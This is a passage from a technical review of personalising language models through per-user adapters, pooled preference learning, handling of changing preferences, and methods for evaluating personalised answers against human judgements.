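For people with a history, Wang and colleagues trained on ten topics and tested on five others. Their method's win rate fell about six points, from 79.4% on familiar topics to an average of 73.2% on new ones. The drop was 19 points for separate LoRAs and about 13 for the strongest competing method. Their method's performance varied by topic, from 76.9% on politics to 69.5% on food.

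A person's history mixes what they like with what they usually ask about. Suppose someone asks mostly about cooking and picks answers with numbered steps 80% of the time, while people across all topics pick them 50% of the time. The person seems to have a 30-point preference for numbered steps. But if people pick them 78% of the time when the topic is cooking, only two of those points are personal. An adapter that has learned all 30 will tend to use numbered steps even where they don't fit, such as in a condolence letter.

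More data about cooking won't fix this mistake. If the estimate is shrunk towards the average for all topics, the mistake even grows with more examples, because they gradually outweigh the prior. The estimate should be shrunk towards what other people choose on the same topic, or the data should cover several topics.

Wang and colleagues try to separate a person's preferences from the conventions of a topic in the written profile that accompanies the adapter. They train a model to summarise the person's history with one topic hidden, and reward summaries that help predict the person's answers on that topic. They reduce the reward if a classifier can tell which topics the summary came from. A learned topic token then supplies the conventions of the new topic, such as how long answers usually are. The results therefore reflect changes to both the prompt and the weights. In the ablation, the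 topic token added about four points and the adapter updates added about ten.

It's less certain that the benchmark measures the right kind of transfer. In the paper's example, a person who likes bubble tea, history and urban planning asks how to relax after a busy day. The winning method suggests a walk through a historic neighbourhood, a history book and a bubble tea. This brings the person's usual subjects into a new conversation, which not everyone would want. The example doesn't show whether a preference for, say, blunt answers carries over across topics.

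### When pooling can reveal individual preferences

All these methods assume that other people's data can teach a model the features on which a new person's taste depends. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a theorem about when this works. As with LoRe and PReF, the learner must estimate both the shared features and each person's weights from people's choices. Kang measures regret, which is how much worse a person finds the model's top answer than their true favourite.

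If people's weights cover every direction in the feature space that could change somebody's best answer, then by the theorem a simple learner's total regret eventually stops growing. Otherwise, the regret of any learner in a broad class keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. For data collected in advance, the number of comparisons needed grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable regret, so a fixed number of extra comparisons halves the regret.

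The model may not learn to score a feature correctly if nobody in the data cares about it. Suppose the features are brevity and formality, and half the people have weights (1, 0) and half (2, 0), so they care about brevity to different degrees and not at all about formality. If the model's feature scores for an answer are wrong by $g$, the error in the overall score for a person with weights $w$ is $w \cdot g$. An error in formality alone, such as $g = (0, 1)$, does not change anyone's overall score. The model could assign formality scores at random and still predict these people's choices just as well.

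A new person has weights (0.5, 1), so they prefer a long formal answer with features (0, 1), which scores 1, to a short informal one with features (1, 0), which scores 0.5. But the model's formality scores are meaningless, so it can't learn from a few of this person's choices how to rank answers to new prompts. If some of the original people had weights (1, 1), the model would have learned what formality is from their choices. The pool needs people who care about different things, rather than about the same thing to different degrees.

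The theorem covers regret only for a fixed group of people, which doesn't include the newcomer. The condition fails within the group only if a feature determines someone's best answer but hardly affects their choices. Suppose everyone has weights (1, 0.01) for brevity and formality, and two answers are equally brief. The more formal one is better, but people choose it only 50.25% of the time, and it would take about 150,000 comparisons to tell that from a coin flip.

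The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone's scores are weighted sums of the same features, and the set of models the learner considers includes the true one.
- Choices follow Bradley–Terry, or its extension to more than two answers.
- The learner finds the best fit exactly, within a suitably bounded set of models.
- In every model in that set, each person's best answer beats the second-best by at least some fixed amount.

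The last assumption rules out the near-tie in the example and also appears to guarantee that the diversity condition holds. If two models predict almost the same choices, their scores must be almost the same, and such a small difference can't reverse a clear lead. Any model that recommends the wrong answer must therefore predict noticeably different choices, and the difference will show up in the data. Kang's theorem for data collected in advance requires only these assumptions, not the diversity condition. The claim that diversity is necessary therefore matters mainly when near-ties occur or when the model must serve people outside the original group, both of which are common in practice.

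The simulations supporting the theorem satisfy the condition and have ten users and ten features. Regret levelled off within the first 200,000 rounds, or about 20,000 choices per user, so pooling can be efficient in the theorem's sense and still need far more choices than any real person would make.

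## Following preferences that conflict or change

Suppose someone picks the shorter of two answers eight times out of ten in March and four times out of ten in September. They may have changed their mind about length. Or they may still like short answers to quick questions, but have spent September asking about a diagnosis, for which they wanted longer answers. The difference could also be noise, since about one in nine people who pick the shorter answer 60% of the time all year would show a gap at least this large. An adapter or reward model fitted to all 20 choices would learn a 60% preference for short answers, which is right only if the gap is noise.

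### Change, context and noise

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) describes behaviour as a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise. If we let the level move over time, this becomes

$$Y_t = \tau_t + s(X_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\tau_t$ is the person's general leaning at time $t$, $s(X_t)$ is the effect of the situation and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Each term needs its own evidence and its own response.

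| Case | Evidence for it | Right update |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | The new choice holds weeks later and in the old situations | Give older examples less weight |
| Context | The choice reverses with the situation, then reverses back | Keep both preferences and tell the model which situation it is in |
| Noise | The same pair in the same situation gets different choices within days | Change little and wait for more data |

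A normal user history rarely shows whether a preference has changed over time or depends on the situation, because date and situation change together. In the example, the September questions are both later and about a diagnosis, so more questions like them wouldn't separate the two explanations. To do that, the developer has to repeat one of the March questions in September.

A person's preferences can vary with context without conflicting. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants a proof for a definition and numbered steps for a computation. These choices would look contradictory in a model that ignored the question. The paper's model gives each student one fixed set of weights on features that describe how well a teaching style suits the question, so the best style can change from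 one question to the next. The system chooses between prompts for simulated students and leaves the language model unchanged.

It's hard to say how much of the variation in people's psychological traits comes from context. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) finds that stable differences between people explain about 27% of it, and concludes that context matters two to three times as much. But *Personas Are Not People* notes that the remaining share, measured on Reddit posts, still contains measurement noise, so context could account for much less.

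*HorizonBench* has better data on change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people named experiences they were planning and, for each one, rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. However, this figure includes any movement that would have happened anyway. Noise alone would produce the same result if each rating had a 13% chance of moving that far. Two weeks is also too short to show that a change lasts.

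Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, compared change over time with random variation. They sorted the writing of 200 researchers and product reviewers by date, divided each person's history into five periods, and measured the difference between the first and last. Reviewers' star ratings differed 2.7 times as much as random variation within one person's history would predict, and their style differed 4.3 times as much. Random variation therefore can't explain all of the difference, but context might, because people were also reviewing different products by the last period. Kim and Kim don't claim that every difference is a change of preference.

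### One model for two opposed preferences

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, start from the fact that one person can want opposite things at different times. Their method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), trains a model on the same dilemma answered both ways. A dilemma might be whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. The model sees it once with a description of a risk-taking person and an answer that fits, and once with a description of a cautious person and the opposite answer. With $x$ for the dilemma, $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two descriptions and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the answers, the loss is

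$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda_+ \log \pi(y^+ \mid x, p^+) - \lambda_- \log \pi(y^- \mid x, p^-)\big].$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on each side, with loss weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ that worked best when equal. PFT's novelty is using both losses in every update. If training alternated between the sides, the second step would start from model parameters already changed by the first, so the result would depend on the order. But that effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it may not explain much of PFT's advantage.

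The training data come from the Value Conflict Dilemma dataset, which has 4,652 items. GPT-4o wrote realistic decisions with two to five options and labelled each option with the preference it serves. The dilemmas cover four oppositions:

- risk-taking and caution
- competition and collaboration
- immediate and delayed rewards
- intuition and analysis

Human annotators agreed with more than 98% of the labels in a sample of 200 dilemmas.

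In the main test, the prompt states a preference and the model must pick one option that fits it. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two sides. All the fine-tuned models used rank-8 LoRAs and about 1,000 examples.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, preference in the prompt only | 55.9% | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the first side only | 60.3% | 64.5% | 79.3% |
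| Ordinary fine-tuning on both sides | 79.6% | 59.8% | 86.6% |
| DPO on both sides | 75.9% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| PFT | 85.1% | 75.0% | 88.9% |

PFT did best on all three models, but on the two larger ones it led the best alternative that also used both sides by only about two points. On a second dataset, about traits such as flattery and short-sightedness, PFT scored the 96.67% highlighted in the abstract, but ordinary fine-tuning on both sides scored the same.

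The one-sided result matters more for personal adapters. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on only the first side raised accuracy on that side from 48% to 85%, but lowered accuracy on the opposite side from 64% to 35%, even though the prompt stated the opposite preference. An adapter trained on someone's bold decisions may therefore fail to follow a plain request for caution.

The abstract also reports "a 44.76% improvement in user-specific preference alignment" from limited user history. In the results table, 44.76 is PFT's average score on Qwen2.5-3B when the model had to select every option that fit. Models fine-tuned on one side scored 21.8 or 28.0, depending on the side, so PFT's gain was 17 to 23 points. This experiment also didn't test learning from history, because the prompt already stated the preference.

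The paper's theory has a similar gap. It bounds the model's error on an untrained preference by that preference's distance from the nearest trained one. Training on two opposite preferences puts everything between them closer to a trained preference, which explains why training on both works better than training on one. But ordinary fine-tuning on both has the same effect, so PFT's extra advantage depends on the claim that paired updates make the model less sensitive to small differences in the description, which the paper states but does not prove.

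PFT puts three items from a person's history in the prompt. The model infers the person's leaning from them and uses a description of it to guide the answer. Everyone shares one set of modified weights, and personalisation comes from profile prompting rather than a separate adapter for each person. This makes it easy to switch between conflicting preferences, but the model still has to work out which one currently applies. Three cautious decisions about work may be of little use in predicting how someone chooses a holiday. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PFT doesn't yet track preferences over long periods.

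### Ways to update an adapter

A developer with a separate adapter for each person can't change whose preferences the model follows through a description alone. When new data arrive, the simplest option is to retrain from scratch on the whole history. Retraining averages out noise, but it weights a choice made two years ago as heavily as one made yesterday, and it takes more compute as the history grows.

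Continuing to train the existing adapter on recent data takes less compute than training a new one, and it quickly picks up both changes in preferences and noise. It can also overwrite lasting preferences that are missing from the recent data.

Giving old examples less weight helps a model follow changed preferences, but leaves it less data to average out noise. Suppose a person makes ten choices a month for two years and then changes their mind, and each choice loses half its weight every month. Three months after the change, the new choices carry 88% of the weight, compared with 11% without discounting. But the total weight never exceeds that of 20 new choices, so noise remains a problem however long the person uses the system. NS-DPO, a 2025 version of DPO, discounts old feedback in a broadly similar way.

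The developer can also update the adapter slowly and keep recent information as notes in the prompt. A note that someone wants detailed medical answers can expire if the interest passes, or move into the training data if it lasts. *PersonaMem-v3* similarly recommends treating short bursts of interest as episodes unless later behaviour confirms them.

### Experiments with dated histories

Kim and Kim tested several of these schedules on the same 200 people. Their test varied the date of the texts, whereas One PEFT Per User's test with irrelevant history varied the topic. They trained each Gemma-3-4B adapter on one period at a time and tested it on the latest 10% of that period's texts. The table gives ROUGE-1 averaged over the last four periods.

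| Update | Paper abstracts | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.301 | 0.302 |
| All data so far | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Newest period only | 0.319 | 0.307 |
| New data mixed with selected old examples | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| Penalty for changing weights that mattered earlier | 0.331 | 0.312 |
| Selected 30% of new data (SPRInG's adapter) | 0.324 | 0.313 |
| SPRInG's adapter with retrieved history | 0.350 | 0.326 |

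On abstracts, the results of training on all the data so far got worse over time. The score fell from 0.319 in the first of these periods to 0.282 in the last, below that of the unpersonalised model. Outdated examples or overfitting could explain the decline. On reviews, the choice of training schedule made little difference until retrieval was added.

SPRInG selects new examples with a score meant to detect drift:

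$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapter}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{adapter}}$ and $p_{\text{base}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to the person's text with and without the current adapter. The first term is high when the adapter has made the text harder to predict, which could mean the person has changed. The second term filters out garbled text. The selected examples beat a random 30% by 0.012 on abstracts and 0.001 on reviews.

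But the results barely changed when Kim and Kim made the second term so large that the first no longer mattered. The method then chose the texts to which the base model assigned the highest probability, so the gain is poor evidence that the score detects a change of mind. They did check 20 people's adapters for memorisation, and the adapters scored about the same on training texts as on held-out ones.

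Most of SPRInG's improvement comes from combining the adapter with past texts in the prompt. The system stores up to 50 texts that the adapter still predicts badly, retrieves up to two that resemble the request, and averages the next-token probabilities it gets with and without them. On abstracts, the adapter alone scored 0.324, retrieved texts alone scored 0.294, and the equal mix scored 0.350. This supports combining a slowly updated adapter with notes in the prompt, although SPRInG keeps texts because they are hard to learn, not because they are recent.

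*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) replaces training with a shared hypernetwork, which keeps a fixed-size summary of each person, updates it from each new batch of texts and generates a LoRA from it. To guard against noise, WASP adds up how much worse the current adapter predicts new texts than the base model does, and updates only when the running total passes a threshold. A single odd choice is therefore less likely to trigger an update than several in a row.

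In a test with 200 reviewers and dated histories, ROUGE-1 was 0.279 without personalisation, 0.329 with an adapter made from only the first batch of at most eight reviews, and 0.336 with WASP's continual updates. Adapters retrained from scratch on the whole history at every step scored 0.326. The first batch therefore accounted for nearly nine-tenths of WASP's gain. Either the reviewers' habits were steady or word overlap is too crude a measure to detect the changes.

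A second test made the changes explicit. Simulated users liked or disliked four film genres and first rated two films from each. Their second batch of ratings confirmed some of these preferences, reversed others and left the rest out. The models then had to predict whether each user would like new films.

| Method | Confirmed | Reversed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 51.0% | 51.3% | 51.0% |
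| Whole history in the prompt | 59.9% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
| Adapter retrained on the whole history | 78.3% | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| WASP, first batch only | 99.3% | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| WASP, updated | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The retrained adapter had two old ratings for a reversed genre and two new ones that contradicted them. Nothing marked which were newer, so it had no basis for favouring the new ones. WASP had trained on 96,000 simulated histories in which the newer ratings were always right, and it learned to follow them. But real people sometimes dislike two comedies in a row and still like comedy. The test shows that WASP can replace an old preference and keep the others, but not that it can distinguish a real change in preference from a couple of low ratings.

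Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, update a model's weights after every exchange, using only what the user writes next. Their method, SDPO, shows the model its own answer with the user's follow-up and compares the probability of each token in the answer with and without that follow-up. If the user asks for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" become less likely once the model has seen the request, and training lowers their probability in future answers. An unrelated follow-up changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

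With a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers for beginners, the updated model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed what it had learned. In another run, the team introduced three compatible preferences one after another, for 500 exchanges each, and the model kept the earlier ones. But these simulated users had only one set of preferences at a time. A real user may want formality for a single email, and SDPO has no separate check for whether a request is that narrow.

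### Forgetting

Work on sequential training usually counts forgetting as a failure, but an adapter ought to forget a preference that the person has dropped. The usual measures can't distinguish this from unwanted forgetting. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small text-classification model on one general task after another. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but ended with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%), so it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

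Recommender systems face this problem because users' interests keep changing. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that a single adapter updated on each new period's data overwrites useful knowledge. Keeping the old adapters and adding new ones doesn't solve this, because each old adapter mixes current and outdated preferences, and a single weight on the adapter can't keep the current ones while dropping the rest. *RAIE* (2026) instead confines each LoRA edit to the region of a user's preferences that has changed.

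### What assistants do now

The personalisation in today's products mostly takes the form of written memory. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, reports that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code's "auto memory" takes notes on their preferences and feedback. This is profile prompting, with no personal weights. (The start-up, First Person Labs, wants to go further.)

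Written memory works badly when a change is only implied. In *HorizonBench*, a simulated user might become a chief executive and start to prefer direct advice without saying so. With the user's history in the prompt, all 25 models in the main test did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. Newer models also had trouble with 200 questions about changed preferences. Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0% when it read only the relevant conversations and 42.0% when it worked from its own notes on them, while GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and 21.5%. The questions are hard because the benchmark keeps only those that five other models got wrong without the history.

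Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 11 points for Gemini and 22 for GPT-6 Astra. When an assistant notices a big event in someone's life, it is therefore better to ask whether their preferences have changed than to guess, because in the human data most events left most preferences roughly unchanged.

The SoulMate chip, a working prototype from the Korean university KAIST, also changes weights. According to Cohen's *The world’s first AI ‘SoulMate’ learns and adapts to you in real-time*, it runs a model with one billion weights entirely on a mobile device. During a conversation, it retrieves passages from a 32-megabyte store of past dialogue. It also saves accepted and rejected answers in a 4-megabyte buffer and uses them as preference pairs to update a LoRA.

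Accepted and rejected answers often share more than 70% of their text, and repeating calculations on the shared text took 73% of the energy used for learning, so the designers built circuits to avoid the repetition. The chip responds in about 0.2 seconds and uses at most 180 milliwatts. At a conference in February 2026, the team showed it changing its style in response to a user's reactions, and they plan to sell it from about 2027. The published figures cover speed and power, but not how well the chip learns a person's preferences or whether it detects when they change.

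Continually updating the weights of a large personal model is still only a proposal. Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, revised in June 2026, argues for models that imitate one person's values and keep training on that person's data as it arrives. He claims that prompting a model with frozen weights can't achieve this, because of the limits of context windows and of the training that turns models into assistants. He rates the overall argument only as "possible". Conflicting and changing preferences would also be harder to handle, because a model that learns from everything a person does will learn their passing moods too, unless something filters them out.

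## Testing whether the personalised model works for real people

A personalised model can score well for reasons unrelated to the person it was trained for. Training may have made it better at the task in general, or it may write longer answers, which people tend to choose. A useful test has to rule out such explanations, and evaluators eventually have to ask the person which answer they prefer.

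### Holding out prompts, topics, people and dates

A random split mainly tests generalisation to new prompts, so each kind of generalisation needs its own test set. Suppose a developer has a year of preference pairs from each of 600 people. The developer uses 500 people for shared training and treats the other 100 as new users. Training uses most of each person's pairs from January to September, leaving out one topic.

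| Test set | Contents | Likely meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | A random tenth of the January–September pairs, on familiar topics | The model memorised its examples |
| New topic | All January–September pairs on the topic left out | It learned subject matter along with taste |
| Later dates | October–December pairs on familiar topics | It learned a passing interest, or the person changed |
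| New people | New prompts from the 100 new users | The shared parts fit the training group too closely |

Each of the last three sets differs from the new-prompts set in one main respect, which makes a drop in score easier to explain. If the later pairs were also on new topics, nobody could tell which change had caused the drop. New users need as many pairs for fitting as seen users have, since otherwise their scores may be lower only because they have less data. Some topics are harder for every model, so it also helps to vary the left-out topic from person to person and to check how far a pooled model's score drops.

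### What to compare the model with

The developer should run at least three alternatives on the same pairs in each test set: the pooled model, profile prompting, and another person's adapter, which has had the same kind of training but on that person's data.

If a person's own adapter picks the answer they preferred 68% of the time, a stranger's adapter 67% and the pooled model 64%, the person's adapter gains four points over the pooled model. The stranger's adapter gains three, so only one point depends on whose data the adapter was trained on. The stranger should have a similar amount of data on similar topics. A cook's adapter may do badly for a tax lawyer only because it was trained on the wrong vocabulary, which would exaggerate how much of the lawyer's own adapter is personal.

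None of these comparisons can show much if there is little room for personalisation.

### What one person's results can show

If a model predicts a proportion $p$ of someone's choices on $n$ held-out pairs, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that proportion, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 65% accuracy on 20 pairs, the standard error is 10.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 86%, so the model could be anywhere from no better than chance to excellent.

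Testing two models on the same pairs helps a little, because only the pairs where they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 20% of pairs, with the personal model right on 12.5% of all pairs and the pooled model right on the other 7.5%. The personal model's true gain is five percentage points, but an estimate from 20 pairs still has a standard error of about 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 620 test pairs from that person. Even Eldagla and colleagues' 200 active annotators had a median of only 225 pairs each, including those needed for training.

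The average gain across people is much easier to measure than one person's gain. With 500 people and 20 pairs each, the standard error of the average is about half a point, assuming that people's true gains vary with a standard deviation of five points. The number of people matters more than the number of pairs. Five people with 2,000 pairs each supply the same total of 10,000 pairs, but the standard error rises to about 2.3 points because those five may not be typical. This is a good reason to be cautious about results from the five most active annotators of Reddit TL;DR.

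Individual results still matter, since a good average can hide people for whom the model got worse. But chance makes people's gains look more varied than they are. If everyone's true gain were five points, the model would still appear to get worse for more than a fifth of them when tested on 20 pairs each. The developer can correct for this by subtracting the variance expected from chance. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 12 points and chance accounts for 10, the true gains have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{12^2-10^2}$, or 6.6 points. Another option is to report results for groups chosen in advance, such as the people who agree least with the majority, because choosing the worst-served people after seeing the scores mostly selects those who were unlucky.

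### Accurate rewards and good answers

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a personal reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs (its "reward accuracy") predicts the quality of the answers it helps produce. They used guided decoding, which leaves the language model's weights fixed.

The first measure was "policy accuracy", which is how often the score used in guided decoding ranks a pair correctly. That score adds the reward to the language model's log-probability. The test on Reddit TL;DR covered 31 new users with 100 pairs each. LoRe had 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. A design with a small separate network for each person had 77% reward accuracy but only 50% to 55% policy accuracy. The language models reached 62% to 65% without a reward model.

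The two rankings of the methods had little in common. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on Reddit TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. With only eight methods to rank, chance alone could shift τ by about 0.3, so these figures don't rule out a moderate correlation.

In the main results on PRISM, a pooled reward model had an accuracy of 77.9%, and the personal models ranged from 52.8% to 74.3%. To save computation, this test used only one pair from each of 139 people. On the full test set, the pooled model's accuracy was 64.5% and the best personal model's was 62.7%. The pooled model was still the most accurate, but the accuracies in the main results were much too high.

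Policy accuracy is still measured on answers that somebody else wrote. To test generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. In each preference pair, the preferred answer is a paper's real title and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. The model then writes its own title, which is compared with the real one. The table shows results for 126 new users with a 7-billion-parameter language model, with ROUGE-1 on a 100-point scale.

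| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 of generated titles |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Eight retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

LoRe and the pooled model differed by 19 points in reward accuracy, but the titles generated with them scored almost the same. One reason may be that the preference pairs used another paper's title as the rejected option. A reward model can often reject that title because it doesn't fit the abstract, even if the model hasn't learned the author's style. The near-identical scores also suggest that the rewards had little influence on which words the language model chose.

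Profile prompting with retrieved examples did best, nearly three points ahead of the best method that used a reward model. Its lead depended on the size of the language model. With 0.5 billion parameters, the same kind of prompt scored 39.9, below LoRe's 41.4. Rezk and colleagues recommend prompting for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Their results provide much less evidence about adapters, because the one method that personalised the language model's own weights has identical published scores at all four model sizes, so they probably ran it on only one.

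The study also shows that a reward model can overrate answers it helped to produce. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the pooled reward model rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point. Another method, GenARM, had a 99.8% win rate when scored by its own reward model, while its ROUGE-1 fell slightly. Developers should therefore not use the same reward model to guide answers and to judge them.

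*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reward accuracy. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer meant to meet those needs and one meant not to. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's needs, giving the suitable ones between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the unsuitable ones about 1.5. They also rated the unsuitable answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the suitable ones.

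The main test gave the models no information about the user. The best accuracy was 75.94%, on questions about lifestyle, by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. This score measures how often the model picked the answer that suits the user without any information about them. When Gemini was given the list of the user's needs, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. General reward models became less accurate when given the user's raw history. When another model first turned that history into a list of likely needs, they regained the lost accuracy and often exceeded their original score.

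Ma and colleagues then used six general reward models to improve the answers of a small language model. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. In another, it supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, which changed the language model's weights. The correlation between the reward models' ranking on the benchmark and the ranking of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

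The benchmark scores tracked the quality of answers better than the alternatives did, but only weakly. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The benchmark identified the reward model that led to the best answers, but the reward model with the lowest accuracy, averaging 54%, led to the second-best answers in both tests. Two of the six reward models also left the language model worse than it was before reinforcement learning, perhaps because training did not penalise it for moving far from its starting point.

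The two studies used the phrase "reward model" for rather different things, and they tested them differently.

| | Rezk and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models compared | Mostly personal, fitted to each user's pairs | General, with no information about the user |
| Correct choice | The title the author wrote | An answer written to meet the user's needs |
| Use of the scores | Guiding each token | Choosing among finished answers, or training the language model |
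| Measure of the output | Overlap with the author's own title | A model judge with the list of the user's needs |

Ma and colleagues' design makes it easier to find a link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the output. The same list of needs defines both the correct choice and output quality, and in the best-of-16 test the reward models score complete answers, as they did in training. In guided decoding, a reward model has to score unfinished text, which it may do badly even if it ranks complete answers well. Neither study tested whether a separate adapter for each person improves answers, and neither asked users what they thought of the results. A developer choosing between reward models should compare the answers they lead to, generated the same way as in the finished product.

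### What strangers think of personalised answers

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used human judgements at every stage of profile prompting. All the systems put facts about the user in the prompt, and none used adapters. The data includes 550 conversations from 50 real users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The judges were three crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, not the people in the conversations.

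To build each profile, a language model read the user's conversations and listed lasting facts and preferences. The three raters made 5,949 judgements of whether the conversations supported these statements. They found problems with an extra 22% of the statements when the conversations came from real people rather than synthetic datasets. In more than half of the doubtful cases, the model had inferred too much from thin evidence, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In some others, it mistook details of a task for facts about the user, as when one user asked for a fictional cover letter and the model recorded the applicant's five years in marketing as the user's own. In a small trial, a classifier flagged unsupported statements for the model to revise, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

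The next stage is to decide which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. The raters made 11,919 judgements and marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five language models marked between 40% and 60%. One model, for example, marked a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, so agreement among model judges is poor evidence that they are right.

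In the final stage, the models wrote one answer using only facts that most raters had found relevant, and another without them. The raters compared the two in random order, on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generic answer) to 5 (strong preference for the personalised one). They made 1,101 judgements across 80 cases. In 54.6% of these, they rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. Language models judging the same answers gave averages between 3.41 and 4.02.

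The model judges also disagreed with the raters about which personalised answers were good. Their correlations with the average human rating ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. The raters' correlation with one another was only 0.33, so we would expect a fourth rater to have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best model judges were therefore nearly as good as another stranger at ordering the answers. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest correlation, but also the most inflated average rating.

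Some model judges favoured answers with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", even when the answers were otherwise nearly the same. The human raters were indifferent to such phrases. Models that used them more often also tended to reward them more when judging, so a model shouldn't judge its own personalised answers.

This study is good evidence that profile prompting often adds little that an outsider can see, but it doesn't show how the users would have felt. A stranger who knows that somebody is a Java developer has to guess what that person would like, and Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the user should ideally be the judge.

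### What the judge knows about the user

The verdict can also change with the information a judge receives. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 requests from the logs of a popular Chinese assistant. Each came with a coarse user profile covering age group, region type, education, life stage, device price, amount of AI use and feedback habits. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile in the prompt, so this was again profile prompting. A trained reward model judged the answers.

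Without the user's profile, the reward model scored the unpersonalised answer higher in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's real profile, that fell to 54.8%, so the unpersonalised answer still won slightly more often. With a scrambled profile, which plays the same role as another person's adapter, it was about 59%. A little over half of the drop therefore came from having the right person's profile, and the rest from having any profile.

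Averages hid large differences between users. The judge preferred personalised answers for 63% of requests from people who often gave both positive and critical feedback, and for 61% from people who were mostly critical. The figure was below 40% for people who gave little or no feedback, who made up about two-thirds of the sample. If each group counted equally, the overall result would be almost exactly even. Profiles were also more useful at the start of a conversation. The judge preferred personalised answers 50.2% of the time when there were no earlier messages and 41.2% when there were, probably because earlier messages already showed what the person wanted.

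Hong and colleagues checked their judge against 800 choices real users made between two answers. It matched 76.9% of them without the profile and 81.9% with it. Eighteen general-purpose language models matched between 55% and 65% without the profile. The profile helped mainly when the answers differed in style, where it raised accuracy by an average of 10.7 points, and didn't help when the better answer depended on understanding the immediate request.

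Human annotators who saw only the conversation matched 82.7% of the users' choices, so most of these choices didn't depend much on who the user was, at least after the team had checked the pairs for quality. A judge can score well on this test by recognising answers that are good in general, so a high score doesn't show that it understands individual users.

### When a model judge is good enough

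Model judges do worst on questions of taste, which matter most for personalisation. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 language models judged pairs of texts where people's preferences were subjective. They picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, barely better than chance, and reward models picked it 58.2% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues tested a more elaborate judge. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics, their stated values and what they said they wanted from AI. Given the person's real conversations with four models, GPT-4o predicted how that person would rank the models. It identified the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants also rated each model, and the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

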